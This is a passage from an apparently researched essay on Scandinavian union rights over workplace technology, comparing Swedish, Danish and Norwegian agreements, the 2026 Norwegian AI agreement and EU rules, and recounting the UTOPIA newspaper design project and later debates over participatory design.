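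The hospital may still buy the system on 7 April against the union's wishes. The Act delays decisions but leaves them with the employer, as the Norwegian rules do. Five weeks is far too short for a study like the fifteen-month one at Örebro, but a union that already knows what it wants may be able to use the time to win training, written rules for the system or a trial period.

The Act also gives the union access to information outside particular negotiations. Under section 19 the employer must keep the union informed about production, finances and personnel policy, and let it examine books, accounts and other documents as far as the union needs them to look after its members' common interests. This right is broader than the one in the Norwegian agreement of 1975, which was confined to programs and machines, but the union has to know what to ask for.

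The Act gives unions a veto over some uses of contractors, but not over investment in technology. Before an employer brings in a contractor to do certain work, it must negotiate with the union. The central union can then forbid the arrangement if it would probably break a law or collective agreement, or go against generally accepted practice in the industry.

Section 32 went further and provided for collective agreements giving employees a share in decisions about how to lead and organise the work. The union at Örebro tried to use this provision in its 1978 demands. In the private sector, SAF, LO and PTK, the white-collar unions' negotiating body, signed a central agreement on efficiency and participation in 1982. It requires firms that introduce important new technology to account for its effects on jobs and the working environment as well as its technical and economic consequences. In firms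 with at least 50 employees, the local unions may hire an outside consultant to examine major changes, at the firm's expense within reasonable limits. But the agreement does not give them the right to approve design methods, which the repair workers had wanted.

### Denmark's technology agreement

The Danish LO and the employers' confederation DA signed a technology agreement in 1981. In 1986 they merged it into their general agreement on workplace cooperation, which is still the basis for private firms in their system. The general agreement works through cooperation committees with equal numbers from management and employees. Either side can have a committee set up in a firm with 35 or more employees.

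Before a firm introduces significant new technology or makes larger changes to its existing technology, the committee must have a chance to discuss the effects, including those on staffing, training and the working environment, as well as the technical and economic effects. The firm should try to retrain or transfer people whose work disappears. If the two sides disagree about the agreement, they can take the dispute to a joint board of the confederations.

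The Danish agreement provides for consultation, with rather more emphasis on joint discussion than the Norwegian text. It has neither the Swedish duty to wait nor the Norwegian right to all documentation. A Danish union with good arguments can do well in a committee, but a management that has already decided loses little by sitting through the discussion. Critics had feared this, and it may help explain why one-week courses for local unionists stayed in demand for thirteen years.

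### What the Norwegian AI agreement binds anyone to do

The Norwegian government signed its AI agreement on 2 October 2026 with LO, Unio, Akademikerne and YS on the union side and NHO (NAF's successor), KS, Virke and Spekter on the employers' side. Scheistrøen reports that the agreement rests on the Working Environment Act and the existing arrangements for employee participation. According to Digi.no's *Ny arbeidslivsavtale om KI* (2026), the agreement's purpose is to make the Norwegian model of working life the basis for the use of AI.

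According to Xinhua, the parties undertake to cooperate on productivity, employees' skills, preventing exclusion and harm to working conditions, and sharing experience of responsible use. A coordination group with members from the eight organisations, state agencies and research institutions follows up the agreement. The Ministry of Digitalisation leads the work and acts as the group's secretariat.

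These commitments require the signatories to meet, cooperate and share what they learn. The agreement does not appear to give stewards at individual firms any new rights or to set deadlines for employers. *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale*, a news agency report in Teknisk Ukeblad, calls it an *intensjonsavtale*, a letter of intent, and a leader of the municipal employers' organisation KS used the same term. On the day of the signing, LO's deputy leader, Henriette Jevnaker, was asked how it would protect the occupations most exposed to AI. She said it was too early to name concrete measures, according to Håbrekke (2026), in *Spillereglene i norsk arbeidsliv må gjelde for tek-gigantene òg*. Her point was that other laws must not give way to AI, and that the rules of Norwegian working life must apply to the technology giants too.

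The 1975 agreement obliged an employer to do specific things that a court could enforce, while the 2026 agreement commits national organisations to work together. The new agreement is far weaker in what it lets a steward demand.

The case for the new agreement is that binding rules already exist, and Norwegian workplaces mainly lack the knowledge to use them. In a June 2026 survey by Akademikerne, the confederation of professional associations, one in four people with higher education reported that union representatives were not involved when their workplace introduced AI. The general agreement and section 4-2 already applied to many of these workplaces, so a third similar rule would probably not have helped them much, but training and good examples might have. Stian Bragtvedt, who studies AI and algorithmic management at the research institute Nordlandsforskning, told Håbrekke that co-determination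 and competence among employees are decisive if AI is to succeed in the workplace.

However, employers may ignore the existing rules because they face no consequences for doing so. In that case, good examples will mainly reach firms that were already willing to follow the rules. The signatories could test which explanation is right by having the coordination group publish, each year until 2029, how many workplaces informed their stewards before introducing an AI system.

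Nagell's charge that the unions have forgotten the conditions they once set for new technology grew out of her book about the Norwegian computer pioneers, *Helt på nett*. She told Hagen it was strange to read the historical documents because the problems so closely resemble today's. On 27 August 2026, the day Nygaard would have turned 100, researchers argued in *Ville ikke la arbeidere bli teknologiens testkaniner* (Aas, 2026) that his ideas about people and technology should inspire today's unions.

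LO does not seem to have answered her publicly, but one can reply that the conditions never went away. Negotiators have renewed the general agreement for half a century, it still gives employees a data shop steward, and the law contains the same duty. Some unions also address the question of power. HK Norge's *Kunstig intelligens i arbeidslivet*, a guide for stewards and safety representatives in shops and offices, has early chapters on why AI isn't neutral and how it changes the balance of power at work.

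The charge holds up better as a criticism of practice. The unions of the 1970s first decided what they wanted from computer systems and then demanded that employers sign it, while the 2026 agreement leaves the concrete measures for later. A union could already use the old clauses to demand the documentation for every AI system at a workplace, but the Akademikerne figure suggests that many would first have to ask to be involved at all.

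### Sweden and Denmark under EU law

Scheistrøen reports that unions and employers in Sweden mostly handle AI through their existing collective agreements and through transition agreements, which help people retrain or find new work. Danish unions also work through existing laws and agreements, with some agreements covering a whole sector and others a single company.

Swedish unions say that AI tools are more than technical upgrades, because they change how employers manage, organise and monitor work. The distinction matters legally because section 11 requires an employer to call negotiations only before an *important* change. An employer can install an AI tool without negotiating if it is just the next version of the office software, but must negotiate first if the tool changes who decides how the work is done.

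Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before putting a high-risk AI system into use at the workplace. High-risk systems include those intended to recruit workers, make decisions about promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate employees, or allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits.

The Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, so it does not cover a program that applies the ward's three roster rules. The learned model that counted refused shifts would probably count as high-risk, because a refusal is individual behaviour and the model uses it to allocate work. A hospital that switched from the program to the model would therefore have a new duty to inform, and Kari's steward would at least know that something had changed.

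The article only requires the employer to tell people that they will be subject to the system. It does not give the union the documentation or a right to be heard. An employer can comply with a single paragraph in an email. Elsewhere, the Act gives an affected person the right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, but this right belongs to the individual and applies only after the decision has been made.

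The AI Act does, however, require new documents. The supplier of a high-risk system must write instructions for the employer that describe its purpose, accuracy and known risks, and public employers must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Using older rights, a Swedish union could ask for the instructions under section 19 of the Co-determination Act, and a Norwegian data shop steward could ask for them as documentation under the general agreement. The EU rule is weak on its own, but it could be more useful in Scandinavia than in countries where unions have no such access. It also allows states and collective agreements to give workers better protection.

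The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted that year, postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. Until then, unions in Sweden and Denmark have to rely on their national rights alone.

Norway is not in the EU, so the AI Act can take effect there only after Norway and its partners have added it to the European Economic Area agreement and the Norwegian parliament has put it into national law. The government circulated a draft law for comment in 2025, and institutions have been preparing. *KI-forordningen kort fortalt* (Tranvik, Gaustad and colleagues, 2026), for instance, explains the new rules to universities and research institutes. Norwegian unions lose little from the delay, because section 4-2 already requires more information than Article 26(7) will.

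### The right to an expert

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes much further but covers far fewer people. It applies to work that companies organise through digital platforms, such as food delivery and taxi rides, where software assigns jobs and often evaluates the workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Under the directive, a platform must describe its automated monitoring and decision-making systems in plain language, including the main parameters, how much each one counts, and the grounds on which a system may block a worker's account. Workers' representatives must receive the full description before the platform uses a system, before it makes changes that affect working conditions, and whenever they ask. The 1975 agreement also required plain language and early information, but it was written when managers could be expected to know the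 rules their systems followed. The directive names the parameters because nobody can assume that any longer.

Employers must also consult the representatives of their platform workers before making decisions likely to introduce such systems or substantially change their use. The representatives may choose an expert to help them examine the matter and form an opinion. Only platforms with more than 250 platform workers in the country must pay for the expert, and only if the cost is proportionate. Member states may limit how often representatives can ask for an expert.

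If a delivery company with 240 riders in Denmark wants a new model to assign orders, the riders' representatives may bring in a data scientist, but their union has to pay. With 260 riders, the company would have to pay. The threshold protects small firms, but it also denies company-funded experts to riders who probably have weak unions and little money to hire their own.

The Norwegian general agreement is more generous, because the firm pays for expert help with any kind of technology unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. The Swedish agreement of 1982 also covers technology in general. Nurses, mechanics and bank clerks gain nothing from the directive, even if a similar model assigns their work. Their right to an expert still depends on the agreements that unions have negotiated since the 1970s.

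The table compares the 1975 agreement with the rules that apply today or will soon. None of them gives workers a veto over the technology itself.

| Instrument | Duty | When it applies | Strength | Expert help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LO–NAF general agreement, Norway, 1975 | Inform stewards in plain language and show them the documentation | Before decisions take effect; in the current text, discussion before the final choice | Information and consultation | In the current text the firm pays unless agreed otherwise |
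| Working Environment Act, Norway, section 12 in 1977, now 4-2 | Inform and train employees and involve them in design | Continuously | Information and participation in design | None in the section |
| Co-determination Act, Sweden, 1976 | Call the union to negotiations | Before deciding on an important change | Negotiation, and the employer must normally wait | Consultant at the firm's expense under the 1982 agreement |
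| Technology agreement, Denmark, 1981, now part of the cooperation agreement | Discuss the effects in the cooperation committee | Before introducing significant new technology | Consultation | No general right at the firm's expense |
| AI agreement, Norway, 2026 | National organisations and the state cooperate and share experience | 2 October 2026 to 31 December 2029 | Letter of intent | Researchers sit in the national coordination group |
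| AI Act, EU, Article 26(7) | Tell representatives and affected workers about a high-risk system | Before use, from 2 December 2027; in Norway only after national adoption | Information | None |
| Platform Work Directive, EU, 2024 | Explain automated systems and consult on them | Before use and before substantial changes | Information and consultation | The platform pays if it has more than 250 platform workers in the country |

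## Designing an alternative: the UTOPIA newspaper system

Agreements and laws let Scandinavian unions question a computer system, but the employer still chose it from what suppliers sold. The third element of the collective resource approach was for unions to help design systems themselves. They tried this in the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981 and dealt with the computers that were about to take over page layout at newspapers.

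The earlier projects had shown why designing an alternative might be necessary. Bødker and Kyng (2018), in *Participatory Design that Matters*, recall a factory in the Iron and Metal project where a new planning system had terminals on the shop floor. Workers could enter data into the terminals but could not look up information such as the status of a job. A club could bargain for training on such a terminal, but if every supplier sold the same kind, even a willing employer had nothing better to buy.

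The project's 1980 research programme, which Lundin quotes, called existing production technology "an insurmountable barrier" to union demands for meaningful work. It proposed a "yet untried offensive strategy", in which the unions would draw up technical alternatives and train themselves. Lundin points out that this strategy assumes technology largely shapes working conditions. If so, a better design could matter a great deal, but it may change little if working conditions depend more on who makes the final decisions in the firm.

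### A union, three research institutions and a friendly supplier

The initiative for UTOPIA came from the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, an alliance of unions for typographers, printers and lithographers in the five Nordic countries. At a newspaper, an assistant editor used to sketch each page, and graphic workers then decided exactly where the text, headlines and pictures went, a task they called page make-up. New equipment allowed assistant editors to place everything themselves. According to Andersen's *UTOPIA and the Metainterface*, many graphic workers were left with jobs that made no use of their expertise, and employers eventually dismissed many of them. The union's chairman, Gunnar Kokaas, thought UTOPIA gave the union an advantage in judging new technology "for the first time".

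The researchers came from the Swedish Centre for Working Life and the Royal Institute of Technology, both in Stockholm, and from Aarhus University. About fifteen people took part. Five were union members, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus, according to *Co-operative Design*, a 2000 retrospective by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who had worked on the project.

Most of the money came from the Centre for Working Life and the Swedish board for technical development. In an earlier version of his paper, Lundin also lists the union and the two universities as funders. The Centre's budget came from a fund that the state financed through a wage tax on all employers, so newspaper owners indirectly helped pay for the unions' alternative.

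The other partners were also unusually sympathetic. The supplier, Liber, was a state-owned publishing company that also sold computer systems. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* was Social Democratic, and the staff owned the Danish newspaper *Information*. Lundin doubts that the project would have happened without this network. Ehn, who led UTOPIA, similarly says that skilled workers, union staff and researchers did not normally have the resources to design tools together over a long period, "not even in Scandinavia".

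### What the typographers could not say

The researchers began as systems designers usually did, by interviewing the graphic workers, drawing diagrams of how information moved through the work, and writing specifications from the results. Ehn admits in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action* (1992) that this was not very successful. The typographers found the diagrams too abstract to discuss.

A diagram of how a newspaper article is laid out might show a text and a picture, with arrows from both to a page. A typographer could add the steps. In Ehn's example, the typographer picks up the body text with the knife, places it at the bottom of its area on the page, and adjusts it to the line. When it fits, the typographer gets the headline, unless there is a picture. This description is correct, and a programmer could build something from it, but it leaves out how to handle the knife and how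 a typographer sees that a page is badly balanced.

Ehn explains the gap with a comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can say what it is, but someone who knows how a clarinet sounds may be unable to describe the sound, even though they recognise it at once. Typographers know good layout in the second way, from seeing good and bad pages, so they can only answer with examples when a designer asks them for the rule.

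So in 1982 the project began to give them something to work on. In the "technology laboratory" it had set up at the Centre for Working Life, it built mock-ups, which were non-working models of future equipment. They had wooden mice and paper menus, and slides projected in sequence stood in for the changing picture on a screen. The group used a box of waxed cards to try out different ways of dividing the work between people. A typographer could use the mock-up to make up a page as if the equipment existed. The researchers called this design-by-doing.

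The typographers could now demonstrate their points as well as state them. One could say that the screen had to be big enough for a full spread (two facing pages), crop a picture as he talked to show what he meant, or show that he got a balanced page with one design and not with another. The designers could reply in the same setting that a screen larger than 22 inches, with more than 2,000 by 2,000 points, would be very expensive. This was more useful than discussing arrows on a diagram, because both sides could see what they would gain or give up.

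The best-known mock-up was an empty cardboard box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. The box reminded them of the proof machine they had used when type was still made of lead. They could imagine having an improved version of that machine and work out how they would use it before anyone had spent much money.

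It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the cardboard mock-ups. At about the same time, the group made joint visits to newspapers, trade shows and suppliers, and spent far more time teaching each other their trades. The evidence also comes from the researchers who invented the method. They chose what future technology the cardboard box would represent, since the typographers could not ask for a printer they did not know was possible. Ehn accepts that this was the designers' responsibility. He also concedes that starting from traditional skills may get in the way of really revolutionary designs. Most users in these projects, he adds, found design work boring, and some were so bored that they stopped taking part.

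The cardboard printer worked because everyone could agree that a real one would print the page shown on the screen. A learned model is much harder to imitate, because somebody playing its part would have to make up its mistakes, and the real model might make quite different ones.

### TIPS and the trial at Aftonbladet

In 1983 UTOPIA published its requirement specifications, which set out what graphic workers should demand of new technology and of how newspapers organised work around it. Lundin reports that unions used them in collective bargaining and local negotiations. Unions could use them whichever supplier a newspaper bought from, so their use did not depend on UTOPIA's own system reaching the market.

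That system was Liber's TIPS, short for Text and Image Processing System. Accounts differ on how much of its design was UTOPIA's. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that the pilot version was based mainly on the project's specification. Bødker and colleagues describe a specification for a system the manufacturer was already developing. The second account is probably more accurate, because it comes from participants who had reason to claim more credit.

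The sources conflict more sharply over whether anybody used TIPS. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, citing Ehn, say that newspapers tested it but that it was "never used". Yet *Co-operative Design*, which Ehn co-wrote, reports that the project studied a pilot installation of the image system "in real production" at *Aftonbladet*. Both statements can be true if "never used" refers to the finished commercial product. Ehn's own account supports this reading. TIPS was on trial at several newspapers when Liber ran short of capital and had to sell the rights, and the buyer was mainly interested in image processing.

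The image part ran at *Aftonbladet* as a pilot, but the complete system, including the page make-up that had been the typographers' main concern, never became a product. Bødker and Kyng, who took part in UTOPIA, now say that the cooperation with the company failed and that the project did not get a viable alternative into use.

Ehn blames the shortage of money and technical competence in small countries, and insists that the model was sound. But the lack of money was predictable, since a union design has to compete with products from much larger firms. By about 1984, Apple's Macintosh was familiarising the public with screens that showed a page as it would look in print. TCO, a Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, later had more success by certifying computer screens that met its standards rather than building anything itself. By 2000, more than 100 million people were using equipment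 with its label.

The trials also raised the question of who would work at the new screens. When an assistant editor's sketch and a typographer's page became the same object on a computer, journalists and graphic workers could both claim the job. The 1985 issue of UTOPIA's newsletter, *Graffiti*, illustrated this as a "battle over the midfield" between them, with the researchers also on the pitch. Ehn maintained that newspapers could divide the work in ways that harmed neither group and remained reasonably efficient. But he feared that the unions' failure to cooperate, rather than the owners or the suppliers, might finally frustrate the project. Lundin's 2011 paper presents this fear as fact, stating that the failure ended the dream. Ehn's caution seems better founded, since Liber's lack of capital is enough to explain the end of TIPS.

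Managers were another obstacle. Bødker and colleagues recall that in the early 1980s management opposed the changes in work that unions suggested, while the unions opposed the technology that management suggested. They are describing Sweden in general, and *Aftonbladet*'s managers may have been more accommodating than most. But even under the Co-determination Act, the employer made the final decision. A newspaper could have bought TIPS exactly as the typographers had specified it and assigned assistant editors to use it. The 1980 programme's assumption that technology largely shapes working conditions was therefore only half right, because the union needed both the tool and an agreement about who would use it.

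The project worked hard to spread what it had learned. Its final report was a 48-page issue of *Graffiti*, published in several Nordic languages and in English. Göransdotter (2024) gives a print run of 45,000, and Bødker and colleagues say that all of the union's roughly 50,000 members received it. Lundin puts the number of workers that the Nordic unions represented at 120,000. By that count, most of them did not receive the report, but it still reached many more people than the typographers in the laboratory. Bødker and colleagues count the experience and the methods, rather than the pilot at *Aftonbladet*, as the main results.

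### Is a planning system a tool?

Ehn and Kyng named this design ideal the tool perspective in 1984, in *A Tool Perspective on Design of Interactive Computer Support for Skilled Workers*. They thought the usual systems perspective made people, machines and materials look alike and reduced work to procedures. In the tool perspective, a computer should serve a skilled worker as a craft tool does, under the worker's control. Designers start from the work itself, and put more effort into professional training than into describing the work in detail. Bjerknes and Bratteteig add the political argument that a tool gives workers power if using it takes special knowledge and the workers as a group control how people acquire that knowledge.

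Page make-up suits this ideal well because one skilled person works on one page and can see the result, and the text and pictures have no interests of their own.

Planning systems are a harder case. ISA-KLAR, the planning system at the Örebro repair shop, would have been a good tool for a production planner, because it would have extended the planner's skill and stayed under the planner's control. But it would also have shaped the mechanics' working day. They would have had no control over the system, so for them it would have been much more like a foreman than a tool.

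Better terminals for the mechanics would help only a little. If the terminals at the Norwegian factory had also shown the status of each job, the workers could have followed the plan more easily, but somebody else would still have made it. The tool perspective alone does not rule out such a system, because it doesn't specify whose tool the computer should be. Ehn and Kyng clearly had shop-floor workers in mind, but their principle applies just as well to the planner.

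One solution is for workers to plan their own work, as the repair workers at Örebro had proposed. A scheduling program could be a real tool for a team that did this. But if the nurses on the hospital ward drew up their own roster, Kari and Bjørn might still both want Thursday night off. The program would then be the tool of the whole ward, and the nurses would have to negotiate a rule for deciding between the two, because no interface can supply one.

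Ehn recognised part of this problem. His 1988 thesis, *Work-oriented design of computer artifacts*, concludes that the tool perspective can be a useful ideal if designers apply it with care. It also warns that people may use the tool metaphor ideologically, and that the perspective can blind designers to the importance of social interaction at work. This blindness does limited damage in a program for cropping pictures but is serious in a planning system, which consists mostly of relations between people.

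A learned model makes the question harder still, because it may not even be a tool for the planner. The head nurse who uses the roster model can't see or adjust the reasons behind a roster. A typographer can use a laser printer without understanding how it works, and the model could likewise still be a tool if the head nurse can spot and correct a bad roster. This takes skill in making rosters, which the head nurse may lose after a few years of accepting the model's suggestions. By Ehn and Kyng's standard, the ward would have to keep training people to make rosters themselves.

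### The typists

Bjerknes and Bratteteig's main criticism of UTOPIA concerns the perforator typists, a group of women in the newspapers' composing rooms who keyed in text that journalists had written on typewriters. Their jobs would last only until the journalists had their own computers. In 1983 Gunnarson and Lodin discussed how the typists could benefit from the new technology by taking over some of the graphic workers' traditional tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it difficult to see any effect of this idea in the work agreements that the project had approved.

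Bjerknes and Bratteteig concluded that UTOPIA continued the history of the guilds and supported graphic workers "at the expense of women and unskilled men". They argued that a project on behalf of one union does not necessarily make working life more democratic, because democracy requires a voice for everyone the system affects. They were not neutral observers, since they belonged to another line of Scandinavian projects, which had the same origin but concentrated on how whole organisations used computers. But their reading of the agreements is specific, and Göransdotter, a design historian writing almost thirty years later, comes to a similar judgement. In her account, the union feared that employers would introduce layout tools that almost anyone could use, which would devalue the graphic workers' skills and lower their wages. Designing tools for experts was an effective response, but it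 also kept unskilled workers out.

This exclusion follows directly from the tool perspective, because a tool that requires a typographer's training protects typographers only if other people can't use it. A typist who was about to lose her job might have been better off with the employers' simpler tool, even at lower pay, since it could have let her move into page make-up.

Ehn had dealt with part of this in 1992, three years before Bjerknes and Bratteteig's article. He named solidarity between different groups of workers as one of the projects' lessons, and said that UTOPIA had found solutions that harmed no professional group. However, the conflict he describes is between graphic workers and journalists, and he does not mention the typists.

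One defence of the project is that graphic workers were in danger of losing their trade, and Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that far more of them had kept it in Sweden than in Britain or the United States. Stronger unions and different laws probably account for much of that difference, and it doesn't show how the typists fared. A better defence is that journalists would have started typing their own articles into computers with or without UTOPIA, so the project did not cause the typists to lose their old jobs. But it was designing the new jobs in the same room, along with the training for them, and the agreements it approved did little to open those jobs to the typists.

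## How far the approach changed Scandinavian workplaces

By the mid-1980s, Scandinavian unions had studied their employers' computer systems, signed agreements about them and helped design one of their own. At an American conference in 1992, the sociologist Philip Kraft and the computer scientist Jørgen Bansler argued that these efforts had not greatly changed daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces, and that neither employers nor national unions had widely accepted the approach. If they were right, the approach was in trouble long before any employer bought a learned model.

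### The evidence that little changed

Kraft and Bansler's main example was UTOPIA. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* bought the new technology, but they report that its management refused to adopt the work organisation the project had planned, and that the journalists' union also opposed it. Because one newspaper is weak evidence about three countries, they also drew on three Danish studies.

Stranddorf's 1989 doctoral thesis had the widest scope, combining a review of the Scandinavian literature with his own case studies. He wrote that attempts to apply the approach had "so far only had little success". Management still held most of the knowledge and resources, while employees disagreed among themselves, lacked interest or found it hard to learn what they needed. He thought large experimental projects were important for developing the strategy but too expensive for spreading it, which would require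 unions to make it the basis of their ordinary work. His sceptical verdict is somewhat more credible because much of the literature he reviewed probably came from researchers who had taken part in the projects and wanted them to succeed.

In a 1990 conference paper, Clausen and Langaa Jensen listed seven obstacles, three of which concerned the workplace. Local unions seldom had enough time and knowledge, they found it hard to identify clear decision points, and management had already made the important decisions by the time employees became involved.

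The other four obstacles were inside the unions. Officials gave technology a low priority and struggled to fit it into their usual work. One or two enthusiasts often did all the work, with little long-term effect. Large parts of the union movement feared that working with these researchers would undermine the policy of cooperating with employers. Many unions used new technology mainly as a chance to recruit each other's members.

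The list, as Kraft and Bansler summarise it, shows how the approach could fail but not how common each problem was. Some obstacles would also have been easier for a union to remove than others. A union with more money could have trained more stewards, but money would not have created a decision point in a firm where management never made one clear decision.

In 1986, Clausen and Lorentzen reported on four Danish cases of new technology. The local unions were mostly on the defensive. They were unprepared, often tried to stop or delay the change, and focused almost entirely on the number of jobs. They could do little about that, so they ended up resigned and felt powerless. These cases are probably the best evidence on daily practice, because they seem to come from ordinary workplaces rather than research sites, but there are only four.

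The three studies are fairly convincing evidence that the approach did not spread, but much weaker evidence on whether it worked for the union clubs that used it. The defeat of an unprepared union is not evidence against unions building up their own knowledge, because that union had not done so. At Örebro, where the union had prepared for two years, the repair workers got to design an alternative. None of the studies, as Kraft and Bansler report them, compares similar workplaces with and without such preparation.

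The small size of Danish firms also made it hard for the approach to spread. According to Kraft and Bansler, Denmark had 6,932 manufacturing firms in 1985, and half of them employed fewer than twenty people. The study group at Örebro had fourteen members. A club in one of the smaller Danish firms could not have spared so many people for fifteen months, and the firm would also have been too small for a compulsory cooperation committee under today's threshold of 35 employees. Most manufacturing workers may still have been in larger firms, but only about one firm in twenty had 200 or more employees.

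Kraft and Bansler thought the main cause was the bargaining system. Rights over technology came from agreements between the central confederations, which had spent decades building good relations with employers and influenced technology informally through joint committees. Local clubs with their own experts and demands threatened this arrangement, but they also needed the confederations to pay for courses and research. The strategy therefore depended on organisations that had reason to distrust it, and Kraft and Bansler doubted it would have much success unless the system changed.

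### Kyng's reply and the question of money

Morten Kyng replied in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994). Bansler and Kraft answered him in the same issue of the journal with *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (1994). They said Kyng had treated their verdict as mere opinion, and they pointed to the Danish studies and their own long-term research on how Danish workplaces introduced technology.

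That answers the charge that Kraft and Bansler had no evidence, but it makes their case rely even more on Denmark, where unions had the weakest formal rights of the three countries. A Swedish union that could delay a purchase for weeks may have done better. Kraft and Bansler had treated the three systems as alike in most essentials, which is reasonable for the ban on strikes but less so for rights over technology.

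Kyng also argued that the researchers had always known the limits of their strategy. He quoted a 1987 passage in which he and Ehn admitted that the strategy took a great deal of a union's resources, and that a local union "cannot really compete with management". Bansler and Kraft called this a ritual disclaimer, because Kyng and Ehn had begun the same passage by calling the strategy "workable and most useful". But both statements can be true. A method can help the clubs that use it and still require more resources than most clubs have, and the Danish studies suggest roughly that.

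The critics had mistakenly written that the national unions and confederations financed the early projects, then cut the money when the unions and confederations saw that the projects challenged the bargaining system. In 1994 the critics conceded that governments had provided the money, and added interviews from 1985 in which the project leaders told Bansler how they got it.

According to Kyng, the Danish Technology Council did not want to fund DUE. Denmark had a Social Democratic government at the time, and people from LO told the council unofficially that its membership would change if it refused. Nygaard said that the Norwegian research council similarly learned that many members of parliament would want to hear its reasons for a refusal. But in Sweden, according to Ehn, LO had changed its policy and begun to criticise the researchers by the end of DEMOS, and its support for UTOPIA was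 lukewarm.

According to the interviews, the Danish LO used its political influence to get a project going, which weakens the claim that the confederations were suspicious of the approach from the start. But Ehn's account supports the claim that they could lose patience with it. The interviews also show how much the researchers relied on unions with friends in government. A later research group without such allies could not have repeated the projects just by copying their methods.

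### From the union to the workshop

Both sides agreed that the approach had changed since the 1970s. Bansler and Kraft described at least three generations of projects, each less concerned with conflicts over work and more with design methods and screens. They accepted that better tools were worthwhile but denied that cooperation between designers and users was democracy at work. A user could help design an excellent screen and still have no say over the pace of work or who kept their job.

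Bjerknes and Bratteteig described the change in 1995 as a move from politics to ethics. In the 1970s, systems developers saw it as their task to give the weaker side knowledge it could use. They worked through the unions and strengthened them. From the mid-1980s, individual developers became responsible for running a fair process in their own projects.

A designer developing a roster system with the nurses on a ward might notice that part-time staff will lose most of their free weekends. In the Iron and Metal project, the designer would have taken this to the union club, which could raise it with management and turn to the national union if that failed. A designer who relies on professional ethics can raise it with the ward manager, who may be paying for the project. Bjerknes and Bratteteig point out that developers, unlike doctors or nurses, have no professional organisation to back them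 in such a conflict.

These projects gave rise to the field of participatory design, in which designers and future users develop a system together. The field kept the mock-ups, prototypes and workshops. But Kyng (2010) writes in *Bridging the Gap Between Politics and Techniques* that most participatory design projects since the early 1990s have had no union partner and do not explicitly mention democratic ideals.

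The AT project, which Susanne Bødker and her colleagues began in 1990 with the Aarhus branch of the Danish labour inspectorate, is an example of the change in practice. Managers took part as well as employees, as Bødker (1996) explains in *Creating Conditions for Participation*. The researchers followed inspectors on their visits, held a three-day seminar with ten of the staff, and installed prototypes in the office for two days. They also wrote a proposal for the branch to replace its terminals with personal workstations and a network.

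The inspectorate's headquarters then decided to buy PCs for the branch. The researchers thought they had lost their chance to develop prototypes as they had intended, and considered giving up. They stayed on as consultants, advised on purchases and taught the staff to adapt a standard word processor. Late in 1991 a new manager arrived who did not share the trust they had built up. By the end, inspectors did their own writing and secretaries no longer typed for them. The branch's cooperation committee had a say in choosing participants but otherwise remained rather passive.

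Bødker does not present this as a failure, and the staff did get better equipment and learn to shape it. But she lists several general problems of participation that the unions of the 1970s would have recognised. Users often join a project without support from their colleagues, and many can't call a meeting in working hours. Management then takes what they say as the view of "the users" and commits them to the system. The union study groups were meant to solve this "hostage" problem.

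The newer projects also succeeded in ways the unions never did. In one Danish project, researchers and hospital staff designed a system for coordinating surgery. Kyng reports that a company founded by the researchers turned it into a product, that the hospital at Horsens made better use of its operating theatres and improved its working environment, and that a second large hospital installed the system in 2009. Earlier, in Norway's Florence project of 1984–87, which included Bjerknes and Bratteteig, nurses helped design a system that a hospital ward kept using after the project ended. UTOPIA's complete system never came into lasting use. If workers mainly need software that fits their work, participatory design without a union has arguably served some of them better.

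Researchers saw what unions had contributed only when they worked without them. Kyng describes a project on equipment for pregnant women with diabetes. After a year, the researchers noticed that they had done more design work with the hospital staff than with the women, because the staff were much easier to bring together. The staff shared a workplace, had established procedures for meetings, and could be paid for taking part. Unions had also spread the results beyond the projects. The early projects produced textbooks and course material for other workers, while most later ones produced research papers, which count for more in a university career.

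Bansler and Kraft say that joint resistance from unions and employers forced the researchers into a narrower, more technical programme. Kyng stresses that unions lost influence from the 1990s and that computers stopped being a special tool of engineers and administrators. Ehn's remarks about LO support Bansler and Kraft's explanation. But the change was also partly the researchers' choice. In 1991 Kyng and the American researcher Joan Greenbaum wrote that established unions "sometimes tend to be stuck in their ways", and saw promise in American businesses' interest in teamwork.

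Bansler and Kraft objected that employers in the United States would be the customers for these methods and would take only what suited them. They mention a Californian firm where managers shut down the electronic bulletin board after employees started using it to criticise personnel policies. The Americans asked "what unions?" when European researchers asked where the union was.

Later participatory designers came to share some of these worries. In *P for Political*, Beck (2002) saw it as a problem that work could count as participatory design without challenging patterns of dominance. In *Reimagining participatory design*, Bannon, Bardzell and Bødker report a widespread sense that the field has lost some of its clarity and identity. By 2018 Kyng had also moved closer to his critics, writing with Bødker that the design techniques had lived on but the idea of promoting democracy together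 with strong partners was "largely forgotten".

### What outlasted the projects

The critics mainly looked for cases where unions had changed a particular system, which leaves out much of what the projects achieved. Bjerknes and Bratteteig credit the early projects with contributing to laws and agreements that still regulated workplace computers in 1995, and the main ones remain in force in 2026. Bjerknes and Bratteteig thought the Iron and Metal project had succeeded because it combined local action with a national strategy, which turned what a few clubs learned into a clause that every club could use.

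Such a clause can have effects that no case study would record, because a manager who expects difficult questions from the stewards may drop the worst features of a system before showing it to them. Nobody knows how often this happened, so the possibility can't settle the dispute, but it is a reason to be careful about concluding that little changed.

DUE's one-week training courses also continued for years after the project ended. Bødker explains that unionists spent much of the week in groups, planning what to do at their own workplaces. This was the help that Clausen and Langaa Jensen found missing. But only a modest number of people took the courses, at most 6,500. Even if each had come from a different manufacturing firm, some manufacturing firms would have had nobody with this training, and the unionised workforce also included people in offices, shops and hospitals.

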